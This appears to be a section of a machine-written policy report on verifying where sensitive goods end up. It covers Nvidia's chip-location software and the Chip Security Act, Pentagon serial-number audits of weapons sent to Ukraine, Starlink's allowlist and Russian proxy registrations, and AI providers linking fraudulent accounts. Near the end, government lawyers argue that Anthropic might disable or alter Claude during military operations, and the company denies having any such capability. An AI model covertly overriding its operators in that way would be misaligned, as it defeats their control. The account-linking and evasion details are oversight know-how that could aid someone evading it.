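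### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, which is mainly a maintenance tool. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, it records power use, how busy the chips and their memory are, the health of the connections between them, overheating, errors and software settings. It also estimates location from the communication delay between the chips and Nvidia's servers. In Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, an Nvidia official described the accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based services. That may be enough to identify which country a chip is in, but probably not if the chip is near a border.

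The software is optional, and the data-centre operator has to install it. A smuggler has no reason to install it, so it is a poor detector of diversion as long as Nvidia leaves the choice to the customer. It could become more useful if exporters made it a condition of sale, because a customer that switched it off would then have to explain why. Nvidia planned to publish the code so that outside researchers could examine it. Avellar and Grunewald expect the location feature to appear first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

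### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. The original version would have required exported chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a looser version with a longer deadline.

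The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require covered chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The mechanism would have to be only as reliable as is practicable with techniques available at enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. It would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would apparently not apply to chips that are already in a foreign data centre and stay there.

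Location pings are one of the permitted mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the others as facility inspections and company attestations, meaning written assurances rather than signed replies from hardware. Rehman counts about four options and notes that any one is enough and that the Commerce Department chooses which. The committee's text could leave a chip with no electronic check, although Avellar and Grunewald describe the bill as requiring location verification.

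The bill as introduced also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains in *The Chip Security Act* that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only when they had such evidence. The group presents this as a privacy protection, but it also argues that chip companies profit from every sale wherever the chip ends up. If that is right, the companies would have a conflict of interest in holding the only record that might show a diversion. They could at least file a daily hash of the location log with BIS.

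The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version. Negotiations were still going on when Rehman wrote on 18 November, and the final text was due in December.

### The dispute over feasibility and security

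In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review first. In March 2026, the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CAIS Action Fund replies that Nvidia has already described location software as "technically feasible to develop". It also objects that nobody could supply the proof at global scale that the trade groups want before any deployment.

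The published evidence is limited, although the supporters are right that the proof demanded is impossible. CAIS Action Fund says ping-based checks are accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). The B200 measurement fits that figure, but the V100's error was more than three times as large. A trial with a few thousand exported chips, some of them secretly moved by the testers, would be much more informative than either side's assurances. Nvidia could run one without a law requiring it.

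Cost seems a weaker objection. IAPS estimated less than $1 million for the firmware, and Transformer reports its estimate for landmarks as 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had worked with two colleagues to compare five kinds of location check. Only physical inspections and pings met all their criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up suspicious cases.

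Some data centres keep their chips off the internet for security, and the trade groups argue that these sites could never comply. The supporters reply that such sites could use inspections or company certifications instead. This is legally sound, but the sites doing the most secretive work would then have the weakest checks.

The remaining objection is about trust. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator met Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over claims that its chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied having any backdoor or "kill switch". Opponents of the bill fear that mandatory tracking would make such suspicions permanent and push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

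CAIS Action Fund answers that a ping can't read a customer's data or turn off a chip. It adds that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says that the bill doesn't require them. The group also argues that tracking could increase exports, because without it the US government's main defence against smuggling is to block sales to whole countries.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's position in an interview with MIT Technology Review in November 2026. As Newsroom America summarises it, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster has an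 obvious interest in the bill, but his account is consistent with the software Nvidia had already announced. However, it covers only whether Nvidia can build the check, not whether a smuggler with a stolen key could defeat it.

Foster also said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to prove it had one before connecting. This would address chips that don't report their location, since a smuggler who kept one off the network could no longer use it normally. It would also be much closer to the kill switch that supporters of the present bill insist they don't want.

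## Government audits of weapons inventories and military AI projects

Location checks on AI chips are still largely untested, but US officials have visited foreign armouries to read weapons' serial numbers for years. These visits are part of Golden Sentry, the Pentagon's end-use monitoring programme for weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) has repeatedly evaluated the programme's work in Ukraine since 2020, so there is unusually good evidence of how a serial-number inventory performs in a war.

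### Routine and enhanced monitoring

Weapons that the US government transfers to other governments get at least routine monitoring. US military staff posted to the buyer's country watch for misuse and unapproved transfers, mostly during visits made for other reasons. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) requires them to record their observations at least once a quarter, but not to locate particular items or check their serial numbers.

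Enhanced monitoring covers the most sensitive items, including items with built-in encryption and weapons that are easy to carry and hide, such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. DSCA now keeps the list of these items on a restricted site, but DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) includes the version in force at the time. That version had 19 entries, including Stinger and Javelin missiles, Switchblade attack drones, portable night-vision devices and Tomahawk cruise missiles. By June 2026 the list had 21 types, and the United States had given Ukraine eight of them, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who reports to Congress on aid to Ukraine.

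The peacetime deadlines for these items are strict:

| Event | What US staff must do |
|---|---|
| Delivery | Check every serial number in the buyer's country within 90 days |
| Each later year | See every item again within a year of the last count |
| Item away on deployment or under repair | Count it within 90 days of its return |
| Loss | Report it at once, and send the buyer's written account within 30 days |

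Staff enter the results in DSCA's central database, the Security Cooperation Information Portal, where each item has a status such as active, fired, destroyed or lost. They also inspect the places where the buyer stores the items.

Staff may fit seals to the containers, if the buyer agrees, to save work at the next count. Only US personnel may control the seals, which makes a seal harder to replace after someone has opened a container. An inspector who relies on an unbroken seal does not check the missile itself.

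DSCA also sends its own teams to assess the buyer and the US staff who monitor the buyer. DSCA chooses the items it wants to see about 90 days before the visit, and the staff must make sure site commanders have their orders at least 15 days before it. A commander who had lent out a missile would have time to get it back. DSCA can order a faster check, but only if it has reason to suspect a violation.

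### The rules for war zones

A US ambassador or military commander can declare an area too dangerous for staff to visit, but this doesn't change the monitoring rules. With permission from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, staff mark the items there as unavailable for security reasons.

The rules change only if the director of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) makes a separate declaration. US officials must then check every serial number before the items enter the area, and DSCA may let the buyer do later counts itself. The buyer must sign a plan for controlling the items and describe how it will count them. It can then submit barcode scans, inventory lists, loss reports or the receipts that units sign when they take equipment.

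The database marks these items "Observed by Partner Nation", which lets a reader distinguish the buyer's reports from counts by US staff. That distinction matters a great deal when the buyer is under suspicion. It matters less in Ukraine, where the government has a strong interest in continued deliveries, although a corrupt officer in its army might not share that interest.

### Blue Lantern and other countries' inspections

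When a manufacturer sells weapons directly to a foreign buyer under an export licence, the State Department monitors the sale through its Blue Lantern programme. Officials make checks before and after State issues the licence. A check beforehand can expose a false buyer, such as the one in the *Otterloo* case. Blue Lantern concentrates on exports that look risky and does not count every sensitive item every year.

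The State Department also monitors some of its own aid. WTTL, an export-trade newsletter, reports that State was responsible for monitoring property worth $311.7 million in Ukraine. State's inspector general found in November 2023 that its bureaus relied partly on the Ukrainian government to do the monitoring. The bureaus were trying new methods, but none had planned to formally evaluate whether the methods worked. In mid-2026 the bureau that handles law-enforcement aid still couldn't send staff close to the front, and it had been without an outside monitoring contractor since March 2023.

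Since 2015, Germany has required some foreign buyers of its small arms to accept on-site checks after delivery. German officials make a few visits a year to see whether the approved buyer still has the weapons. The prospect of a visit may discourage resale, but officials can't tell from so few visits how much of Germany's exported stock is still with the approved buyers.

### The Ukraine evaluations

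The inspector general's first evaluation, in 2020, dealt mainly with night-vision devices and found that their serial numbers were on stickers that could fall off or become illegible with use. The evaluators recommended permanent markings and wanted Ukraine to receive no more of the devices until it reported losses on time.

In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, the US military suspended its counts of sensitive items in Ukraine and most embassy staff left. Thousands more items then arrived when almost no one was there to count them. US staff began counting at transit hubs in Poland in July and resumed limited counts inside Ukraine by October. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) had no written procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December.

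According to the January 2024 evaluation, inventories were overdue on 2 June 2023 for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of sensitive items in Ukraine, or 59 per cent by value. The evaluators also traced a random sample of 303 items. Between February 2022 and March 2023, US staff had counted 15 of them in Ukraine and 47 at the transit hubs, and Ukrainian forces had counted 73. On 1 April 2023, 192 of the 303 were overdue. DoD OIG blamed a shortage of staff, travel restrictions, the late procedure and weak controls on what went into the database.

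DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) followed in June and found that Ukraine had reported the loss or destruction of sensitive items worth $62.2 million by late November 2023. Almost all the items reported up to July 2023 were night-vision devices, but later reports covered a wider variety. Where reports gave the date of the loss, the final version took an average of 301 days to complete, about ten times the limit. Investigators would struggle to trace a stolen missile after ten months, when witnesses may have moved to another unit or died.

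The same evaluation found that the US military's European Command did not consistently analyse the loss reports. The evaluators recommended that the command review them for signs that Russia had captured an item. The command refused, saying that this would change the programme and so needed DSCA's approval. That is a weak reason not to review them, since the reports were the main source on where the missing items had gone.

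DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that 12 per cent of items were overdue in May 2024, a much lower share than before.

| Date | Share of items overdue | Value of overdue items | Value of all sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | 87% | not given | not given |
| 2 June 2023 | 60% | $1.005 billion | $1.699 billion |
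| 31 May 2024 | 12% | $200 million | $2.61 billion |

According to the DoD OIG press release, compliance rose from 40 to 88 per cent while the number of items grew by 81 per cent. The release dates that growth from June 2023, but the evaluation gives 81 per cent growth from April 2023 and 63.8 per cent from June. The evaluation also reports that the number of overdue items fell by 73.2 per cent. Combined with 63.8 per cent growth, that would leave about 10 per cent of items overdue, rather than the 12 per cent implied by the compliance figure. These discrepancies are small compared with the improvement, but they show that auditors also make record-keeping errors.

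Most of the improvement came from US staff comparing the database with Ukraine's quarterly reports, which listed items by serial number. The US armed services also began sending serial numbers before shipment. In a sample of 141 items that came directly from US forces, 137 were in the database within 45 days of transfer.

Weapons from other donors remained a problem. When an ally wants to pass on American weapons, it asks the State Department for permission, and the Pentagon's staff may never hear about the shipment. State had stopped sending its approvals to DSCA because they introduced errors into the database. The evaluators sampled 175 items that had reached Ukraine's register through such transfers, and 52 had no inventory data at all. Of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample, only one had a record of a first count.

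### Why an overdue inventory is not evidence of diversion

An item is overdue if nobody has recorded a count within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of its previous count. Overdue status measures the age of a record and gives little information about the weapon.

An auditor who looks only for overdue items could investigate a missile that was fired in combat and miss one that was stolen. Suppose a Javelin missile enters the database on 1 April 2022, and a Ukrainian unit fires it on 10 May without writing down the number. The missile becomes overdue for a count at the end of June and stays overdue until somebody records that it is gone. Suppose an officer steals another missile and sells it the day after a count. Its record will stay up to date for almost a year.

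The first case seems to have been common. Ukrainian forces didn't track the firing of Javelins and Stingers by serial number in 2022 and 2023. Two-thirds of the items overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and nine in ten of those had never been counted in Ukraine. More than half of the items never counted were expendable, mainly Javelin and Stinger missiles. DoD OIG concluded that Ukraine had probably fired many of them in combat, and the US staff in Kyiv agreed.

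Some overdue items may never have been in Ukraine. The evaluators found a group of Stinger missiles and launcher grips that the State Department had approved for transfer from an allied country. The database listed them under Ukraine, but 99 per cent had no inventory information. A US office in the donor country told the evaluators it believed the ally had never sent them.

The rise in the compliance rate to 88 per cent needs the same caution. When Ukraine reports that it has fired, lost or destroyed an item, US staff mark it inactive and remove it from the overdue list. This is correct if the report is true, but an officer who wanted to sell a missile could report it as fired, and the false entry would improve the compliance rate.

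Ukraine's reports listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired that later turned up in its forces' own stock. These were probably innocent errors, since a thief would have had no reason to correct them, but they show that an item could leave the active list while still in a store. A useful further check would be to compare each unit's reported firings with its combat records and look for units that reported firing far more missiles than their neighbours in similar fighting.

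The inspector general's January and June 2024 evaluations both state that measuring diversion was beyond their scope. A separate criminal investigation service handles allegations of diversion. The Intercept (2025) cites the improvement in Ukraine as a case where tracking meant that "more of the leaks get plugged". Better tracking may well discourage theft, but the evaluations counted late inventories, so they can't show whether diversion fell.

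In its report for April to June 2026, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve relayed the US military's statement that it had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of the weapons given to Ukraine. All the losses Ukraine had reported occurred during combat operations. The US government does not count battlefield capture as illicit diversion, although Ukraine must report it, so the statement does not rule out the possibility that Russia captured a Javelin and took it apart.

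In Israel, by contrast, the same programme's records became less complete, according to DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025), as summarised by Defense News reporter Noury (2025). In November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the items under enhanced monitoring, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. Officials also couldn't track 42 deliveries, with more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment to its forces. The investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions.

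The auditors warned that hostile forces in the region could acquire items that nobody was accounting for. The fall from 69 to 44 per cent means the United States would probably take longer to discover that a missile was missing, but it doesn't show that hostile forces acquired any.

### A correct serial number and changed software

Even an inventory count done on time shows only that an item with the right serial number is in the right place. An attack drone would pass the count even if the buyer had altered its software so that it could fire without an operator's approval. Commerce Department inspectors face a similar limitation when they count exported AI servers.

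DSCA requires US staff to report any indication that someone is tampering with a weapon or reverse engineering it. But its manual chapter does not include a routine for finding altered software, such as comparing the installed version, or its hash, with an approved one. Staff might notice a forced panel or an unfamiliar cable, but they would have no reason to notice a few changed lines of code. Some of the detailed checklists for each type of weapon may require more, but they are in a restricted database.

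A few of the rules come closer to covering configuration. Some sales carry extra conditions, which the buyer pays for; DSCA's examples are frequent testing and electronic monitoring. Encryption devices have their own tracking systems. A government that wants to pass on electronic-warfare equipment must also state whether it will remove the contents of the equipment's database. None of these rules is a general software check, but the United States could add one to a particular sale as an extra condition.

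Repairs would be a good opportunity to check whether a system's software has been altered. Between April and June 2026, remote advice from US technicians, depot repairs and work by allies restored 108 Ukrainian weapons and radars to full working order. Systems that Ukraine can't fix itself go to US facilities in Germany, where a technician could read out the software and compare it with the manufacturer's record, without the cost of an extra inspection or the danger of a visit to the front.

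Staff would still have to interpret a mismatch. The US Army credits remote advice, Ukrainian repairs and locally made parts with keeping equipment working "well past conventional limits". Equipment maintained this way may differ from the factory's record for good reasons. The supplier would have to update its record after every authorised repair, or the check would flag so many legitimate changes that staff would stop investigating them.

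### Audits of military AI projects

In June 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of how the department governed and protected its AI data and technology. The inspector general found that military organisations and contractors did not consistently set up their systems to generate reports of user activity. They also did not consistently require strong passwords, lock idle systems or review their networks for unusual activity.

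The missing activity reports matter most for detecting diversion. If an engineer on a targeting project copied a model's weights to a private disk, an activity report might show that the engineer's account read several hundred gigabytes in one night. Without that report, an investigator who became suspicious a year later would have little to examine.

The audit did not establish that anyone had stolen or altered a model. Its findings also predate the military's wide use of large language models, so they are poor evidence of how well projects keep logs today. They do show that even an organisation with strict security rules can leave basic logging switched off.

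In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had begun an inventory of its AI projects but had no complete plan for finishing it. A preliminary count in 2021 had listed 685 unclassified projects. The auditors wanted the Pentagon to develop a reliable way to account for its AI projects.

A list of projects is much less detailed than a serial-number inventory, because one project may produce dozens of versions of a model, and each version may run on hundreds of machines. To track models the way Golden Sentry tracks missiles, the Pentagon would need a register with the hash of every approved version, the machines authorized to run it and the person responsible for each copy. Auditors could then check each declared machine against the register.

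## Connection records kept by satellite and AI service providers

A satellite terminal contacts its supplier's network whenever anyone uses it, so the supplier can check the terminal remotely at any hour and refuse service if it fails the check. By contrast, an inspector has to travel to a missile to check it against a register, and the rifles that Boko Haram bought in Niger worked without any contact with the factory.

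When a terminal connects to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, it identifies itself so that the network can route its data and bill an account. The network also needs the terminal's approximate position to choose a satellite, and can calculate its speed from successive positions. A company that keeps an AI model's weights on its own machines can learn more, because every prompt passes through those machines and may show what the customer is trying to do.

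### How Russian forces used Starlink

SpaceX blocks Starlink inside Russia, but Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that terminals began working as they neared the Ukrainian border. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Russian buyers imported them through other countries and opened accounts there in the names of front people. Khimich (2026) writes in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* that Russian forces were using stationary terminals for battlefield communications by the end of 2023.

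SpaceX's records would therefore have shown a foreign customer's terminal operating in eastern Ukraine. This was not suspicious in itself, because a terminal that a Polish volunteer had bought for a Ukrainian brigade could have looked much the same in them. Ukraine has about 200,000 terminals, by The Insider's count, and only half came through official channels.

Russian forces later put terminals on drones, which let operators steer them in real time over long distances despite jamming. Ukrainian intelligence had noticed terminals on long-range Shahed drones by spring 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*. More recently, one drone with a terminal could pass orders to a group. On 26 January 2026, a drone controlled through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours. The next day, another reportedly hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed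 six people.

### The allowlist of February 2026

According to DroneXL (2026), Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, gave Musk evidence of the Russian drones. By 31 January, Starlink was cutting off terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than 90 km/h. Starlink can enforce a speed limit without knowing who owns a terminal, but the limit also stops friendly drones and doesn't affect stationary terminals, such as one in a trench.

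The second measure was an allowlist that the Ukrainian government compiles and SpaceX enforces. Under rules in force since 2 February, a terminal may operate in Ukraine only if its identifiers are on the list. According to Hvylya, a source told The Atlantic that SpaceX had built its part "programmatically in a day".

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* set out separate routes for registering terminals. Everyone had to supply the terminal's identifier, as well as the kit number from the box and the account number if they had them.

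| User | Route |
|---|---|
| Soldiers | A communications officer enters the details in DELTA, the army's battlefield management system |
| Companies and public bodies | An application through Diia, the government's online portal |
| Civilians | A visit to a government service centre with an identity document and tax number, bringing every terminal if there is more than one |

The ministry refused to let civilians register online, for security reasons. Soldiers could register their own terminals without transferring them to their units, which was sensible because the army relied on donated equipment.

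The allowlist also cut off legitimate users. Officials initially updated it once a day, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access*, and the ministry told applicants to wait up to 48 hours. Power cuts had slowed the service centres, where queues formed early in the morning. Users could not check whether a terminal was on the list, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*. The ministry said that who would run the database and how to appeal against a block were security matters when asked about them.

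Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said that Ukrainian units had problems only where they had not registered in time (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*, 2026). But Hvylya describes a Ukrainian drone unit whose terminals lost their connection above 80 km/h, so the pilots had to land and wait for new registrations. Outsiders can't calculate the allowlist's error rate without a count of such cases.

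### The effect on the fighting

Starlink traffic in Ukraine dropped sharply on 4 February and then stayed at about 25 to 30 per cent of its earlier level. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* takes these figures from the network analyst Doug Madory and the internet company Cloudflare, and suggests that Russia had found no way around the block. That is plausible, but the 75 per cent drop also includes traffic from any Ukrainians who never registered, so it does not measure Russian use alone.

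The evidence that the shutdown reduced the fighting is weaker. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, and a source there credited the shutdown with reducing Russian attacks. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the count on 1 February was unusually high. Engagements also fell two days before the traffic did.

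Ukraine then regained more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, according to calculations based on data from the Institute for the Study of War. A more conservative estimate, for sectors near Zaporizhzhia and Huliaipole, was 49 square kilometres. General Oleksandr Syrsky claimed that Ukraine had regained more than 400 square kilometres over a month. NATO officials linked the gains directly to the shutdown, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area. Russia's internet censor also slowed Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone footage, on 10 February.

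Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, expected slower communication and poorer coordination, "but not the collapse of command systems". Russian troops still had radios and cables. The Kyiv Independent also notes that their small, dispersed assaults hardly needed Starlink.

The effect on long-range drones is easier to believe. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, had regularly posted videos of strikes 50 to 250 km behind the front, but The Insider found no such videos from the start of February. The Institute for the Study of War observed that Rubikon still posted strikes along the front but stopped naming the places, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted*. Rubikon might have wanted to hide its difficulties, so its videos are an imperfect count of its strikes.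 Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 per cent less effective.

Russian officials denied any effect. A deputy defence minister said drone operations had continued as before, and the head of military communications claimed that a few units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy. Meanwhile, Russian soldiers and war bloggers complained that command posts had lost their video feeds.

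### Registration through other people

Russian forces then tried to get their terminals onto the allowlist by paying Ukrainians to register them. The table lists cases that Ukraine's security service announced in 2026. The descriptions of the methods are allegations, not court findings.

| Announced | Place | Terminals | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Odesa region | Not given | A couple agreed to register terminals for $30 each |
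| 24 July | Kyiv | 76 | Forged passports and help from a postal worker |
| 25 July | Dnipro | More than 1,000 | Other people's personal data, used at postal branches |
| 18 August | Izium | 27 | A local agent registered them |
| October | Not given | 148 planned | An 18-year-old tried to activate them |

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a recruit found through Telegram registers one terminal in their own name, and a handler then presses them to bring in others. Ukrainian officials also said that Russians were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals.

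The allowlist accepted these terminals because a real person had vouched for each one. In the Dnipro case, the security service (SSU) says the suspect registered his first terminal with bank details from his Russian handler, then recruited straw buyers. A search for registrations that shared a bank card or postal branch might have stopped him, but a limit on terminals per person would not have. In the Kyiv case, the SSU says the postal worker helped the suspects get around the verification rules, so even in-person checks depended on honest staff.

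One of the 27 terminals from Izium later turned up with Russian soldiers in the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region, according to Ракурс's *Российский агент зарегистрировал для оккупантов 27 «Старлинков»*. Its location alone would not have exposed it, because Ukrainian forces also use terminals over occupied territory. But Ukraine registers soldiers and civilians separately, and there is little reason for a civilian's terminal from Izium to be across the front. Comparing location with registration should therefore catch such cases, except close to the front line, where a civilian's terminal may be only a few kilometres from Russian positions.

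Investigators can use one discovery to find more. When Ukraine exposes an agent, it blocks every terminal that person registered. A Ukrainian hacker group also set up fake registration services on Telegram, which collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees. The group identified 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for money, and the defence ministry confirmed the operation.

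By spring, terminals already activated in Ukraine were being sold at prices that could exceed 100,000 roubles, according to UNN's *Russian troops are increasingly bypassing Starlink blocking through accounts of Ukrainian citizens*. Beskrestnov also found that Russians had reused a terminal from a lost Ukrainian drone because nobody had reported the loss and asked for the terminal to be deactivated. Lost terminals therefore need to be reported promptly so that they can be removed from the allowlist.

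The arrests described in 24 Канал's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов* and earlier reports show that recruitment continued into the autumn, but they do not show how many terminals went undetected. Khimich argues that a service freely available to civilians cannot reliably keep out hostile users. That seems right, but recruiters kept looking for proxies at these prices, which suggests that the allowlist made access harder.

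### When the supplier restricts the approved user

In October 2026 the same controls restricted Ukraine's own forces, some of which use Starshield, a more secure military version of Starlink. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) explains that special accounts identify Starshield users and exempt them from the speed limit. On 14 October, however, their terminals began losing connection at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h.

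Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) reports that Reuters's unnamed sources said the order came from inside the White House, though one official said it did not come from the president. Sources who spoke to Axios denied that the administration was involved. A Ukrainian charity's drone specialist thought a software fault was also possible.

On 24 October, Musk said SpaceX had throttled the civilian service because Ukraine's military had violated its terms by using it for offensive drone strikes. He maintained that the US government controlled Starshield, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said the same day that both services had returned to their earlier speeds.

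The Starshield speed limit returned in November. Taradiuk (2026) reports in *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says* that it was 161 km/h, too slow for interceptors to catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Zelensky told reporters that SpaceX had denied imposing restrictions and blamed a technical issue, but that he didn't believe it. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that two soldiers said the limit was still in place. On 25 November, a Ukrainian representative said restrictions remained, according to *Представитель Украины заявил о сохранении ограничений на работу Starshield* (Ведомости, 2026).

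Musk was accusing Ukraine of diversion, if the term includes forbidden use by an approved buyer. Unlike an army disputing a missile inspection, which keeps its missiles in the meantime, a drone unit can lose its connection overnight. SpaceX's network logs should show when the limit was changed and by whom, which would help distinguish an order from a fault. But SpaceX and the US government are both parties to the dispute. Germany, which reportedly pays for Ukraine's Starshield service until April 2027, could ask for regular hashes of those logs as a condition of the next contract.

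### Linking accounts at AI companies

AI companies also have customers who register under someone else's name. A provider can compare payment cards, phone numbers, network addresses, devices, active hours and the wording of prompts across accounts. Several matches together can connect accounts that look unrelated, though any single match is weak evidence.

A hypothetical provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to barred users. Ninety per cent of the barred users and 5 per cent of the others hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), so a search for VPN use would return 900 barred accounts and 49,950 others. Half of the barred users, but only one in 10,000 of the others, use a payment card shared by more than ten accounts. A search for accounts with both features would return 450 barred accounts and about five others.

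This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent. A company that gave 50 employees one card and one VPN would match both, so the provider should look at how the accounts behave before closing them. Employees would probably ask about different things at different times, while false accounts might take turns sending variations of one prompt, each stopping just below its usage limit.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of model extraction, which means training a model on another model's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach, so checking accounts one at a time could have missed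 most of them.

Anthropic based its attribution on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. In the DeepSeek case, it also cited shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and said it had traced accounts to particular researchers. This combination is much stronger evidence than a Chinese network address alone. But Anthropic competes with all three companies and holds most of the records, so outsiders have to trust its account or persuade it to let an auditor examine the records.

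OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts, including state-linked ones. In one case from February 2025, it banned users who wrote prompts in Chinese, worked during mainland Chinese business hours and seemed to be typing by hand. They were using ChatGPT to edit sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool that they said was for Chinese security services. Language and working hours suggest a country but can't identify an employer. The link to the security services rested on the users' own descriptions, and they might have exaggerated to sell the tool.

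These counts cover only the accounts that a company found and chose to report. A rise from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better detection.

### Models that anyone can download

The monitoring tool in OpenAI's report appeared to run on a version of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets people download. OpenAI could ban the accounts used to help build the tool, but it could not switch off the tool. Neither could Meta, because a downloaded model runs without contacting its developer. A download log may record who first downloaded the files, but a user can then copy them to any number of machines.

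In November 2024, Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a Chinese military adaptation of Llama. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese army's main research body, had described it in a paper that June. They had further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to answer military questions. Reuters could not establish that the Chinese armed forces had put ChatBIT into service.

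Meta replied that its terms forbade military use and that it had not authorised the Chinese army to use Llama. The adaptation became known because the researchers published it. Meta had no usage records that could reveal the breach, so it could not have detected similar work by a military laboratory that kept it secret. Days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

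Some users of downloadable models still leave connection records with cloud companies. A group without its own AI chips may rent them from a cloud company, which knows the account and how much computing it used, though it may not know which model is running. An army that uses its own data centre doesn't leave these records with a cloud company.

### Models on classified networks

A supplier can also lose the ability to monitor a closed model when the customer runs it on a classified network. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, had gained 1.3 million users in five months and handled tens of millions of prompts.

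A court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon dealt in part with what a supplier can see or change on such a network. Anthropic had refused to remove limits on the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon held that a company's policy should not restrict lawful military use. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and Anthropic sued.

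Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon was crossing its limits. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, answered in a court declaration that the company had no back door or remote kill switch. He said its staff could not log in to a military system to alter the model and could not see what military users typed. Anthropic could supply an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

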